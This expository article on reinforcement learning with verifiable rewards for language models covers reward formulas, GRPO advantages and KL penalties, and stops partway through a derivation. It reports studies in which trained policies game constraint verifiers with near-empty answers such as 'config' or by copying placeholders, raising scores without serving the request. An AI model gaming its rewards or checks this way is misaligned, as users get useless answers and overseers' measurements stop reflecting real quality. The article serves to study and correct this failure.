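# Combining Verifiable Rewards with Quality Rewards and Penalties in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models

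## Verifiable rewards and what they leave unscored

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method of training language models in which a program scores the model's answers. The program might compare a number with the known solution to a maths problem, run code against tests, or count the words in an essay. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually apply RLVR after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and to follow instructions.

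The program's check often covers only part of what the user wants. Take the prompt "Explain why the sky is blue, in at most 40 words." The request is the task that the user sets, here an explanation of the sky's colour. The constraint is a condition that the answer must also meet, here the limit of 40 words. A good answer might be:

Air molecules scatter short wavelengths of sunlight much more strongly than long ones. Blue light therefore reaches the eye from every part of the sky, while red light passes mostly straight through.

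That is 32 words, so it passes. So does this:

> Scattering.

A verifier is a program that returns 1 if an output meets a stated condition and 0 if it does not. Here it counts the words and compares the count with 40, which it does without error. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026), a paper on training software agents to obey written rules, points out that a verifiable reward is exact about the conditions its author wrote down, which may differ from what the author meant. Some verifiers do make mistakes. In that paper's training data, 71 runs completed their task but broke a rule, and in 26 of them the rule had wrongly blocked a legitimate action. Better code can fix such errors, but a correct word counter will still accept "Scattering." because that answer has fewer than 40 words.

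### The RLVR objective

The model being trained is called the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. Given a prompt $x$, the policy assigns a probability to every possible answer $y$. A rollout is one answer sampled from the policy. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model from before training.

RLVR got its name from Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Earlier work had already trained models on answer matching for mathematics alone, as the report acknowledges. Lambert and colleagues extended the idea to several skills and made it the last stage of a general training recipe. Their objective is

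$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[v(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The first term is the average verifier reward over the policy's answers. *Tülu 3* gave a correct answer 10 points and any other answer none. The second term is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's answers. It is zero if the two models assign the same probability to every answer. An answer that has become a hundred times more probable has a log ratio of about 4.6. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty, and so limits how far the policy drifts as training increases the verifier reward.

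Lambert and colleagues trained on 29,946 prompts. Half were mathematics problems with known answers, and the other half were ordinary instructions combined with constraints like the word limit above.

The objective itself was older. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the first term was the score of a reward model, a network that learns from human or model preferences to give an answer a numerical quality score. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen ($y_c$) and one rejected ($y_r$), and training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss

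$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

If one answer scores two points higher than another, the probability that a rater would prefer it is 88%. Only the difference between the scores enters the loss, so the scores have no natural zero and no maximum. This makes them awkward to add to a verifier's 0 or 1.

Quality scores can also come from an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade an answer or decide whether it meets a criterion. The judge in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later model family from the same institute, scores chat answers between 0 and 1, sometimes after comparing them with a reference answer. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) have their judges rate answers in whole numbers from 1 to 10, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and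 creativity.

Designers have good reasons to prefer a verifier where one is available. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, a program returns the same score every time, almost instantly and with almost no compute. A reward model is an approximation, and training can push the policy towards answers that it overrates. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. The book also says that programs can't check most open-ended helpfulness, and it leaves that to learned rewards. Some laboratories divide their prompts this way. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on an open model, describes using rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and a reward model for tasks that no program can check.

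The sky prompt falls on both sides of that division. A program can check its constraint, and its request is open-ended.

### One verifier for each constraint

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, built a training method around prompts of this mixed type and called it IF-RLVR, for instruction following. They took instructions from a public dataset and appended one or more constraints to each, using a list of conflicts to avoid contradictory pairs. Every type of constraint has its own verification function in Python. The constraints come from 25 templates in IFEval, an older benchmark, and 29 new ones that cover skills such as copying, counting and formatting. For a prompt with $n$ constraints, the reward is a weighted sum:

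$$R(y)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,m_i\,v_i(y).$$

Here $v_i(y)$ is the verifier's result for constraint $i$, and $m_i$ and $w_i$ are a multiplier and a weight that the designer sets.

If every product $w_i m_i$ equals $1/n$, the reward is the fraction of constraints that the answer satisfies. Yoon and colleagues use this form, as does *MDP-GRPO* (Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026), a study of training on prompts with several constraints. *Olmo 3* gives a reward of 1 only if the answer satisfies all of them. An answer that meets four constraints out of five receives 0.8 under the first rule and 0 under the second. The choice affects how much a policy learns from near misses. Under either rule, an essay on the wrong subject, or no essay at all, can receive the full reward, because the request does not appear on the right-hand side of the formula.

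### From scores to updates

The training algorithm has to turn these rewards into changes in the policy. *Tülu 3* used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. Most of the later work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which does without the second network. GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with one another. The advantage of rollout $i$ is

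$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r},$$

where $r_i$ is that rollout's reward, and $\bar r$ and $s_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the rewards in the group.

Every token (a word or part of a word) in the rollout receives this same advantage. A positive advantage raises the probability of those tokens in that context, and a negative one lowers it.

Suppose that GRPO draws four rollouts for the sky prompt and the verifier scores them 1, 1, 0, 0.

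| Rollout | Verifier reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The 32-word explanation | 1 | +1 |
| "Scattering." | 1 | +1 |
| An accurate explanation in 55 words | 0 | −1 |
| A rambling answer in 70 words | 0 | −1 |

The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are exactly +1 and −1. This follows the convention in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), which divides the sum of squared deviations by the group size. Dividing by one less would give ±0.87. *Olmo 3* does not divide by the standard deviation, which would give ±0.5. *Physics-R1* (2026), a paper on training models to solve physics problems, notes that a reward of 0 or 1 allows at most two advantages in a group, one for the answers that pass and one for those that fail. The first two rows therefore get the same advantage under any of these conventions, and GRPO reinforces the full answer and the nearly empty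 one equally.

If a share $p$ of the group passes, each passing rollout receives an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which grows as passes become rarer. If "Scattering." were the only one of eight rollouts to stay within the limit, its advantage would be about +2.65.

Rewarding all valid answers equally can also favour some kinds of answer, because some pass more often than others. Suppose the policy's full explanations stay within a 40-word limit 60% of the time, while its one-word answers always do. The average reward is then 0.6 for a full explanation and 1 for a single word, so training favours the single word even though the verifier gives no extra reward for brevity. Other constraints favour short answers more strongly. Pyatkin and colleagues mention a request for a tiramisu recipe in which no word may occur twice. A usable recipe can hardly avoid repeating "the" or "add", and every further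 sentence is another chance to fail. Yoon and colleagues found that constraint satisfaction rose while response quality fell in all five model configurations they trained with IF-RLVR.

Answer length also affects how much weight each token gets in the update. The original GRPO averages the update over the tokens of each answer, so each token in a one-word answer gets much more weight than each token in an answer dozens of tokens long. *Olmo 3* instead averages over all the tokens in a batch to avoid this kind of bias. Neither method of averaging takes the content of the answer into account.

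### What a quality term has to do

A verifier gives all valid answers the same score, even when some are better than others. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) describes a similar loss of information when a designer collapses an LLM judge's grades to pass or fail, because the reward no longer reflects how well an answer met the criterion. Cole recommends keeping at least three grades. A verifier that only counts words has no grades of helpfulness to keep, so information about helpfulness has to come from another source.

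A quality reward must rank valid answers without letting invalid ones win. For a single constraint, let the total reward be $v+\lambda q$, where $v$ is 1 for a valid answer and 0 otherwise, $q$ is a quality score between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ is its weight. An invalid answer earns at most $\lambda$ and a valid one earns at least 1, so any $\lambda$ below 1 keeps every valid answer ahead. Partial credit lowers this limit. With five constraints and a reward equal to the fraction satisfied, each constraint is worth 0.2, so $\lambda$ must stay below 0.2 if quality is never to outweigh a constraint. A raw reward-model score has no fixed range, so no weight can guarantee that valid answers stay ahead. A designer can instead use a gate, a rule that counts one reward only if another check has passed, so that an answer that fails the verifier gets no quality bonus.

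GRPO makes the weight harder to choose, because the advantage depends on how rewards differ within a group. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) points out that when a reward has several parts, only the parts that vary among a group's rollouts affect the normalised advantage. In the table above, a bonus of 0.1 for the 32-word explanation would raise its advantage from +1 to about +1.09 and lower that of "Scattering." to about +0.90. Both answers would still become more probable, and the gap between their advantages would be small.

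If all four rollouts pass, the verifier reward alone gives each an advantage of zero. The group then provides no training signal, even if three of its answers are empty. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues call this zero-variance collapse. Adding the same bonus of 0.1 to the one good answer raises its advantage to +1.73 and lowers each of the others to −0.58. A bonus of 0.001 would give the same figures, apart from the effect of the tiny constant that most implementations add to the denominator. Dividing by the standard deviation can therefore make a minor quality term, including any errors in it, the entire training signal. Without that division, as in *Olmo 3*, the 0.1 bonus would give advantages of +0.075 and −0.025, so it would stay as small as its designer intended.

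When every rollout in a group fails, an ungated quality term gives the best of the invalid answers a positive advantage, however small $\lambda$ is. A gate prevents this by keeping every advantage in the group at zero.

Whether validity should always come first is debatable. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues have in mind legal templates and machine-readable output, where an answer that breaks a single rule is often unusable. For the sky prompt, many readers would prefer the accurate 55-word explanation to "Scattering.", but a strict ordering ranks "Scattering." higher. Methods differ in how strictly they put validity first. Designers have combined the verifier with a KL penalty, a length penalty, a reward-model score used as a threshold or added as a number, an LLM judge that acts as a gate or imposes a deduction, and a bonus for answers that are likely under the reference policy given the request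 alone.

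## What valid but poor answers look like and how they are measured

A valid but poor answer passes every verifier but serves the request badly. "Scattering." was an invented example, but training on verifier rewards produces real answers that are equally unhelpful. Pyatkin and colleagues give an example from a model that had learned to put the constraints ahead of everything else. The prompt describes a flower shop that sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each and would sell 25 more for every yuan it took off the price. The user asks which price cut earns the most. The prompt also sets four constraints: use the word "interview" at least five times, include the words "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder", highlight at least six passages, and write at least 972 words.

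A price cut of $x$ yuan gives a daily profit of $(40-x)(20+25x)$, which peaks at 10,404 yuan when $x=19.6$. The printed answer includes none of this working and only repeats the five required words in bold. Each repetition adds to the word count, the keyword count and the number of highlights. A worked solution with some padding could have met the same constraints.

The examples from Yoon and colleagues are short instead. The last column shows their judge's scores out of 10 for the policy's answers before and after IF-RLVR.

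| Request | Constraint | Answer after IF-RLVR | Quality before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain what a Python function does | Repeat no word more than five times | "config" | 7, then 1 |
| Define preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads | Write a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points | The four terms, with no definitions | 5, then 1 |
| Explain relativistic speed | End every sentence with an emoji | A one-sentence definition, then "Every sentence ends with an emoji." | 5, then 2 |

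Some of these shortcuts follow from the constraint, as when a minimum length encourages padding or a limit on repetition encourages very short answers. But the policy trained with a rule about bullet points left out the definitions, even though that rule doesn't limit content.

### Measuring constraint satisfaction

Two benchmarks supply most of the evidence on constraint satisfaction. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, introduced IFEval, which has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint. They used only constraints that a short program can check, to avoid relying on human ratings, which are slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, or on LLM judges, which can be biased or not good enough. To write the prompts, they attached one to three randomly chosen constraints to a basic request, used a language model to find and remove illogical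 combinations, rephrased the rest, and edited the results by hand.

IFEval reports accuracy at the instruction level and the prompt level, each in a strict and a loose form. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual constraints that the answers meet. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which the answer meets every constraint. The strict form checks the answer as the model wrote it. The loose form also checks versions that remove the asterisks marking bold or italic text, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these, and it accepts the answer if any version passes. It therefore accepts an answer that meets the constraint only after an opening line such as "Sure, here it is:" is removed. It can also wrongly accept an answer that exceeds a word limit, if removing a line brings it under the limit.

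By 2025, models with as few as two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that developers had fitted their models to its 25 constraint types, and built IFBench to test this. It has 300 prompts and 58 new constraints, separate from those they used for training. Most of the requests come from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations with a chatbot. The constraints include writing every $N$th word in French, using only words whose length is a prime number, and keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. When the benchmark came out, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%.

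Neither benchmark checks whether the answer serves the request. According to Yoon and colleagues, Artificial Analysis, a widely used site for comparing models, bases its instruction-following rating on IFBench's constraint scores alone.

### Measuring response quality

To measure quality separately, Pyatkin and colleagues removed the constraint from the prompt and had GPT-4.1 score how well the answer served the remaining request. For the sky prompt, the judge would be given "Explain why the sky is blue" and the answer "Scattering.", without the 40-word limit, so it could not credit the answer for being brief as the user had asked. Yoon and colleagues use the same grading prompt with newer judges.

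AlpacaEval 2 measures the quality of answers to ordinary requests. An LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, and the score is the model's win rate. The requests have no appended constraints, so the benchmark can show whether training on constraints has changed how a model answers requests without them.

### What IF-RLVR does without a quality term

Pyatkin and colleagues applied IF-RLVR to Tülu 3 8B DPO, a version of Tülu 3 already trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. IFEval rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and IFBench from 25.5 to 44.6. The IFBench gain shows that the policy learned more than the training constraints. On word-level constraints, such as the rule about prime lengths, accuracy rose from 7.0 to 48.1.

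Over the same training, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Other skills changed much less. Accuracy fell from 84.3 to 83.2 on grade-school mathematics and from 68.7 to 66.4 on a broad test of knowledge. GPT-4.1 also preferred the original model's answers on both IFEval and IFBench when it was not shown the constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues called this over-optimisation and proposed adding a reward-model signal to counter it.

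Verifier rewards do not always have this effect. The original Tülu 3 recipe started its RLVR stage from the same DPO model, using a mixture of mathematics and constraint prompts. IFBench rose only to 28.9, and AlpacaEval 2 rose slightly, to 34.5. A modest gain in constraint satisfaction can therefore come without a loss of quality, but the two runs used different algorithms and data, so they don't show which difference protected quality.

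Yoon and colleagues saw quality fall in five configurations: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without a reasoning phase before the answer, and Tülu 3 8B DPO. The training set had 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. They trained with GRPO, using eight rollouts per prompt and a weak KL penalty ($\beta=0.001$). Averaged over the five configurations, constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93, while response quality, scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

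Constraint satisfaction rose most and quality fell most on prompts with word-level constraints, where answers also became much shorter. For Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning, the average answer across IFBench shrank from 485 tokens to 152, while constraint satisfaction rose from 22.22 to 41.44 and quality fell from 3.98 to 2.16.

The damage also appeared on three other benchmarks, in which an LLM judge checks answers against a list of criteria for both constraints and content. Across nine metrics and five configurations, the IF-RLVR model beat its starting point in only 14 of 45 comparisons. Six of the 14 came from Qwen3-4B with reasoning, which improved on most metrics. Tülu 3 8B was more typical. Its score for format and length rose from 51.43 to 55.35, but its score for usefulness and factual accuracy fell from 58.89 to 49.99.

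### Released models

Developers rarely release a model trained on constraint verifiers alone, so it matters whether the same pattern also appears with a full training recipe. The *Olmo 3* family allows a fairly direct check because its developers published models from before and after the reinforcement learning stage. Yoon and colleagues compared three such pairs on IFBench and found that the later model satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers in all three.

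*Olmo 3*, the developers' own paper, reports figures that mostly agree. The AlpacaEval 2 scores here are from the length-controlled version, which corrects for judges' preference for long answers.

| Model | IFBench after DPO | IFBench after RL | AlpacaEval 2 after DPO | AlpacaEval 2 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 28.3 | 41.6 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 34.4 | 47.6 | 78.6 | 74.2 |
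| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 34.4 | 68.1 | 78.6 | 69.1 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 29.3 | 32.3 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 36.3 | 39.7 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

Olmo 3.1 Think 32B comes from the same training run as Olmo 3 Think 32B, continued from 750 steps to 2,300. With the extra steps, its IFBench score rose by 20.5 points and its AlpacaEval 2 score fell by 5.1. Think 7B's small rise on AlpacaEval is close to the typical variation between repeated runs, which is about 1.2 points.

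These figures can't isolate the effect of constraint verifiers, because the same stage also trained the models on mathematics, code and general chat. Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B lost the most on AlpacaEval 2 but gained only 3.4 points on IFBench, which suggests that something else in the mixture contributed. A smaller experiment in the same report provides better evidence. When the team trained on IFEval-type prompts alone, higher IFEval scores went with lower AlpacaEval scores, but a mixture that included judge-scored chat largely avoided this trade-off.

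Yoon and colleagues also tested frontier models, averaging the scores of three judges: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models with higher constraint satisfaction tended to have lower response quality. All the models they tested on the request alone did well, and those with the highest constraint satisfaction lost the most quality when the constraint was added, so the lower quality was not due to weaker models. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a full explanation that scored 9.33. After the researchers added a constraint to include exactly five numbers, its whole answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which scored 2.00.

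That comparison shows only a correlation, since the models differ in many ways and outsiders know just part of how each was trained. Yoon and colleagues note that some models in the low-quality group were trained with reinforcement learning for instruction following, which fits their proposed cause but doesn't establish it.

### When the constraint itself lowers quality

Following a constraint can lower the quality of an answer even when there is no reward hacking. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. The best summary that obeys this rule will almost certainly be worse than the best summary without it. A model that writes the best possible alphabetical summary has done exactly what the user asked, but a judge given only the instruction to summarise, without the alphabet rule, will still mark it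 down.

It helps to write the two sources of loss separately. Let $q(y)$ be the quality of answer $y$, let $Q_x$ be the quality of the best possible answer to request $x$, and let $Q_{x,c}$ be the quality of the best answer that also satisfies constraint $c$. Then

$$Q_x-q(y)\;=\;\underbrace{(Q_x-Q_{x,c})}_{\text{price of the constraint}}\;+\;\underbrace{(Q_{x,c}-q(y))}_{\text{avoidable loss}}.$$

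Reward hacking belongs to the second term. Nobody can observe $Q_{x,c}$, but it is at least as high as the quality of any valid answer. If the policy gave a valid answer $y_0$ before training and a worse valid answer $y$ afterwards, the avoidable loss is at least $q(y_0)-q(y)$. In the Python example, the original answer scored 7 and already obeyed the limit on repetition, so the limit didn't force the trained policy to write "config". At least 6 of the points it lost were avoidable.

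The same reasoning applies to larger-scale figures from Yoon and colleagues. They grouped the prompts by whether the answer passed the verifier before and after training. Quality fell by an average of 2.05 points on prompts where the policy failed before training and passed afterward, and by 1.26 points where it passed both times.

The 1.26 is more informative because the original policy had already found valid answers to those prompts that the judge rated higher, so the loss was avoidable. The 2.05 is harder to interpret because the earlier answers broke the constraint and may have been better for that reason. The difference between the two figures does not measure how much the constraint itself lowers quality, because the groups contain different prompts. Prompts that the policy failed before training probably have harder constraints, which may lower quality more and may also lead the policy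 to take more drastic shortcuts.

Some of the loss of quality was clearly avoidable, even among the newly passing answers. The original policy's definitions of the four musical terms failed the verifier because they lacked the "!?!?" markers. Putting the markers in front of the same definitions would have fixed that. Yoon and colleagues trained another policy with a likelihood bonus, in a method they call CALIF, and it wrote a valid list that included definitions and scored 6.

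The fall on AlpacaEval 2 gives independent evidence, since its requests have no appended constraint to pay for.

Benchmark designers try to exclude such conflicts. Pyatkin and colleagues had people check that each constraint suited its request and looked for prompts on which a model could not satisfy both. But their published list still includes constraints such as "Only output this sentence here, ignore all other requests." Another tells the model to repeat the request with its first word changed and not to answer it. A model that obeys these constraints has behaved correctly, but a judge given only the request should score its response close to the minimum. The training constraints include similar instructions to copy the prompt without answering it. IF-RLVR therefore sometimes correctly rewards a policy for ignoring the request, and the policy may learn to ignore requests in other prompts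 too.

Yoon and colleagues, however, found the largest losses on word-level constraints, not copying constraints. The word-level category includes some of the IFBench rules that lower quality most, such as the alphabetical one, as well as undemanding rules such as starting the answer with a verb. Following the constraints therefore probably lowers quality substantially in the same category where hacking appears worst, and the category averages don't separate the two effects.

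In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models problems in mathematics, question answering and programming, and kept the problems that each model solved. From each correct answer, they extracted five constraints that it already met, covering its length, keywords, style, method and structure. They then added these constraints to the problem and ran the model again. The original answer would still have been correct and valid, so the model could meet the constraints without giving up correctness.

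All 21 models did worse. Averaged over the three subjects, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 91.4% of the problems it had solved before, the highest share of any model, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 65.4% of its own. In a separate test with up to 16 required keywords, eight models satisfied more than 94% of the constraints on average but solved only 84% of the problems.

Part of this drop occurs even without constraints. As a control, Qi and colleagues reworded the mathematics problems to make them as long as the constrained versions, without adding any constraint. Six models solved about 95% of the problems they had solved before, compared with about 89% when the constraints were present. Qi and colleagues call the effect of rewording negligible, but it accounts for roughly half of the drop. Distraction could explain the rest. They found that attention to the constraint tokens was higher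 in failed answers than in successful ones, and suggest that the constraints distract the model from the problem.

Most of these models were not trained with IF-RLVR as a separate experiment, so the result describes a general weakness, not an effect of verifier rewards. It complicates the frontier comparison in particular, because when a model's quality drops after someone adds a constraint, the drop could come from the constraint itself, a shortcut learned in training, or distraction. Comparing a policy with its own earlier version on the same constrained prompt removes much of this ambiguity, because the earlier version faced the same distraction. The experiment covers only problems with a known answer, so it is unclear how far the result applies to essays and explanations.

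### What judge scores can settle

Almost all the evidence on quality comes from LLM judges. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, warn that small changes, such as moving an instruction or reordering the options, can shift judge scores by as much as the improvements that papers report. They recommend reporting how well judges agree and testing each judge with altered and adversarial inputs. Yoon and colleagues used three judges for the frontier models but only GPT-5.6 Sol for the five small ones, so the figures of 2.05 and 1.26 depend on a single judge.

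The *Olmo 3* report observes that LLM judges tend to favour long answers, and Pyatkin and colleagues' grading prompt lists depth among its criteria. When a policy's answers shrink to a third of their former length, some of the fall in score may therefore reflect brevity that a user would not have minded. The prompt also includes an instruction to consider how well the answer conforms to "the constraints", although the researchers have removed them. A judge might ignore that wording or guess what the constraints were.

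These problems affect some conclusions more than others. Even an imprecise judge can tell "config" from an explanation of a function. If the same judge scores both versions of a policy on the same prompts, its general harshness or generosity cancels out of the difference, but a preference for length does not. A fall of 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, in the same direction for all five configurations and with similar results on AlpacaEval 2 and the criteria-based benchmarks, is hard to attribute to the judge. A difference of a tenth of a point between two remedies could be due to the judge.

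A quality score of this kind cannot measure how good an answer could have been under its constraint. That would require a judge that is given both the task and the constraint and compares the answer with other valid ones. But a judge that is given the constraint may reward answers for following it, which the verifier has already done. Researchers can also count shortcuts directly by using prompts designed to expose them.

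*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of failure in training where a model grades answers against a list of criteria. It evaluates the results with three judges from different model families. In the first kind, the training grader gives credit for a criterion that the other judges mark as failed. In the second, the grading is accurate, but the criteria favour answers that judges without the list rate worse overall. A more reliable grader would fix only the first kind. The distinction also applies to constraint verifiers. "config" is an example of the second kind, because the verifier counted its words correctly.

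## KL regularisation: holding the model near its starting point

The KL penalty in the RLVR objective might already prevent answers like "config". The reference policy rarely explains a function with a single word, so penalising divergence from it should discourage such answers. Whether it does depends on the coefficient $\beta$ and on how closely real training follows the objective.

### The best policy under the penalty

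For a single prompt, with reward $r(y)$ for answer $y$, the objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

Since $r(y)=\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The values in the denominator do not sum to 1. Dividing them by their sum, $Z$, gives a proper distribution:

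$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*].$$

The term $\beta\log Z$ does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

With a verifier, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is $e^{1/\beta}$ for every valid answer and 1 for every invalid one. If a share $p_{\text{ref}}$ of the reference policy's answers is valid, the optimal share $p^*$ satisfies

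$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}.$$

Training to the optimum therefore multiplies the odds of a valid answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. The reward and $\beta$ affect the optimum only through their ratio. *Tülu 3* gave 10 points for a correct answer, and with that reward $\beta=0.05$ has the same optimum as $\beta=0.005$ with a reward of 1.

Suppose 20% of the reference policy's answers are valid, with an average quality of 3, and the other 80% are invalid, with an average quality of 5. If $\beta=0.5$, the odds of a valid answer rise from 0.25 to about 1.85.

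| | Reference policy | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of valid answers (quality 3) | 20% | 65% |
| Share of invalid answers (quality 5) | 80% | 35% |
| Mean quality | 4.6 | 3.7 |

Mean quality falls by 0.9 even though the valid answers are no worse than before. They have only become more common.

### What happens among the valid answers

All valid answers get the same factor, so their probabilities relative to one another stay as they were in the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy answers the sky prompt with a full explanation 99% of the time, 60% of those explanations stay within the limit, and its other answers are all "Scattering." About one in 60 of its valid answers is then "Scattering." That proportion is the same at the optimum for any $\beta$ above zero.

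The penalty does not favour good answers either. If half of the valid answers in the table score 4 and half score 2, the optimal policy still produces both kinds equally often, although a policy that produced only the better half would satisfy the constraint just as often. Changing the proportions requires a reward that differs between valid answers.

If a trained policy is at the optimum, the average quality of its valid answers to any one prompt should be the same as before training. Yoon and colleagues found that quality fell by an average of 1.26 points on prompts where the policy passed both before and after IF-RLVR, which suggests that their penalty did not stop the policy from drifting.

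With $\beta=0$, every policy that gives only valid answers is optimal, including one that always writes "Scattering." The training algorithm then determines which of them the policy reaches. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO without the penalty by grouping answers into a few recurring types. If type $i$ makes up a share $s_i$ of the valid probability, then in their model

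$$\frac{ds_i}{dt}=\kappa\,s_i\Big(s_i-\sum_j s_j^2\Big),\qquad \kappa>0.$$

With shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the sum of their squares is 0.38, so at first only the most common type grows. It eventually ends up with all the probability.

In this model, the type of answer that comes to dominate is the one that was most common at the start, which is not necessarily the emptiest. But for a constraint such as "use no word twice", the reference policy's few valid answers may be mostly short, and GRPO would then amplify those. The model also assumes that every answer of a given type is equally valid, so it leaves out the advantage one-word answers gain by passing more reliably.

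### Tests of stronger penalties

Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with IF-RLVR at seven values of $\beta$ from 0 to 0.05. Higher values reduced the loss of quality on IFBench, and at 0.05 quality ended at its starting value of 3.98. But at that setting constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22 to 23.00, about 4% of the gain at their usual $\beta$ of 0.001. Their likelihood bonus, CALIF, preserved quality with a larger gain in constraint satisfaction, and this mostly held without a KL penalty.

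The two measures move together partly because a small divergence limits every kind of change. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, if a score has a range of $R$, its average under the policy can differ from its average under the reference policy by at most

$$R\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]}.$$

In the worked example, the divergence at the optimum is about 0.47, so mean quality can fall by at most 0.97 and the pass rate can rise by at most 49 percentage points. Quality actually falls by 0.90 and the pass rate rises by 45 points, both close to these limits. Keeping the policy close enough to its starting point to guarantee its quality also prevents it from learning much about the constraint.

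*IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) trains on verifiable constraints and also has an LLM judge check whether each answer fulfils the user's intent. It normally uses no KL penalty ($\beta=0$). With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, setting $\beta$ to 0.005 lowered IFEval accuracy from 83.73 to 82.62 and the average over 12 tests of general ability from 67.18 to 65.88. The IFEval difference is about six prompts out of 541, too few to show harm from a single comparison. But there is no sign that the penalty helped general ability, as limiting drift might.

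Guo and colleagues also measured hacking directly, using trap prompts that can be gamed with a known shortcut. In one, the policy must write a blog title inside double angle brackets, and the prompt shows the format with the word "title" as a placeholder. Copying the placeholder instead of writing a title counts as a hack. Without the judge, the hacking rate was high even with the KL penalty. It was highest, at 66%, in a run with neither the judge nor the penalty, where only scripts checked the answers.

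They concluded that KL regularisation cannot effectively prevent reward hacking. Their experiment supports this for $\beta=0.005$, a tenth of the value at which Yoon and colleagues recovered the original quality. A stronger penalty might have reduced the hacking, but it would probably also have removed most of the improvement in constraint satisfaction. A very weak penalty may also be worse than a moderate one. Mroueh (2025) reports in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that Lambert and colleagues had already observed hacking on verifiable constraints when the penalty was weak.

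### Why trained policies miss the optimum

The sweep's results do not match the closed-form optimum. For a reward of 0 or 1, $\beta=0.05$ multiplies the odds of a valid answer by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. If the reference policy passed once in a million attempts, the optimal policy would pass 99.8% of the time. Partial credit weakens this effect, but not enough to explain the results. If an answer that misses one of five constraints still earns 0.8, the odds of a fully correct answer relative to that one rise by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55.

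The measured rate was 23%. IFBench uses constraints that were absent from training, which lowers the rate, but the policy trained with $\beta=0.001$ reached 41.44 on the same benchmark. The stronger penalty must therefore have stopped the policy well short of the optimum.

Normalised advantages make the mismatch larger. Mroueh derived the optimum for GRPO with a verifier reward, assuming that each round of training finds the exact best policy before new rollouts replace the old ones. If $p$ is the pass rate in the previous round, the multiplier on the reference odds becomes

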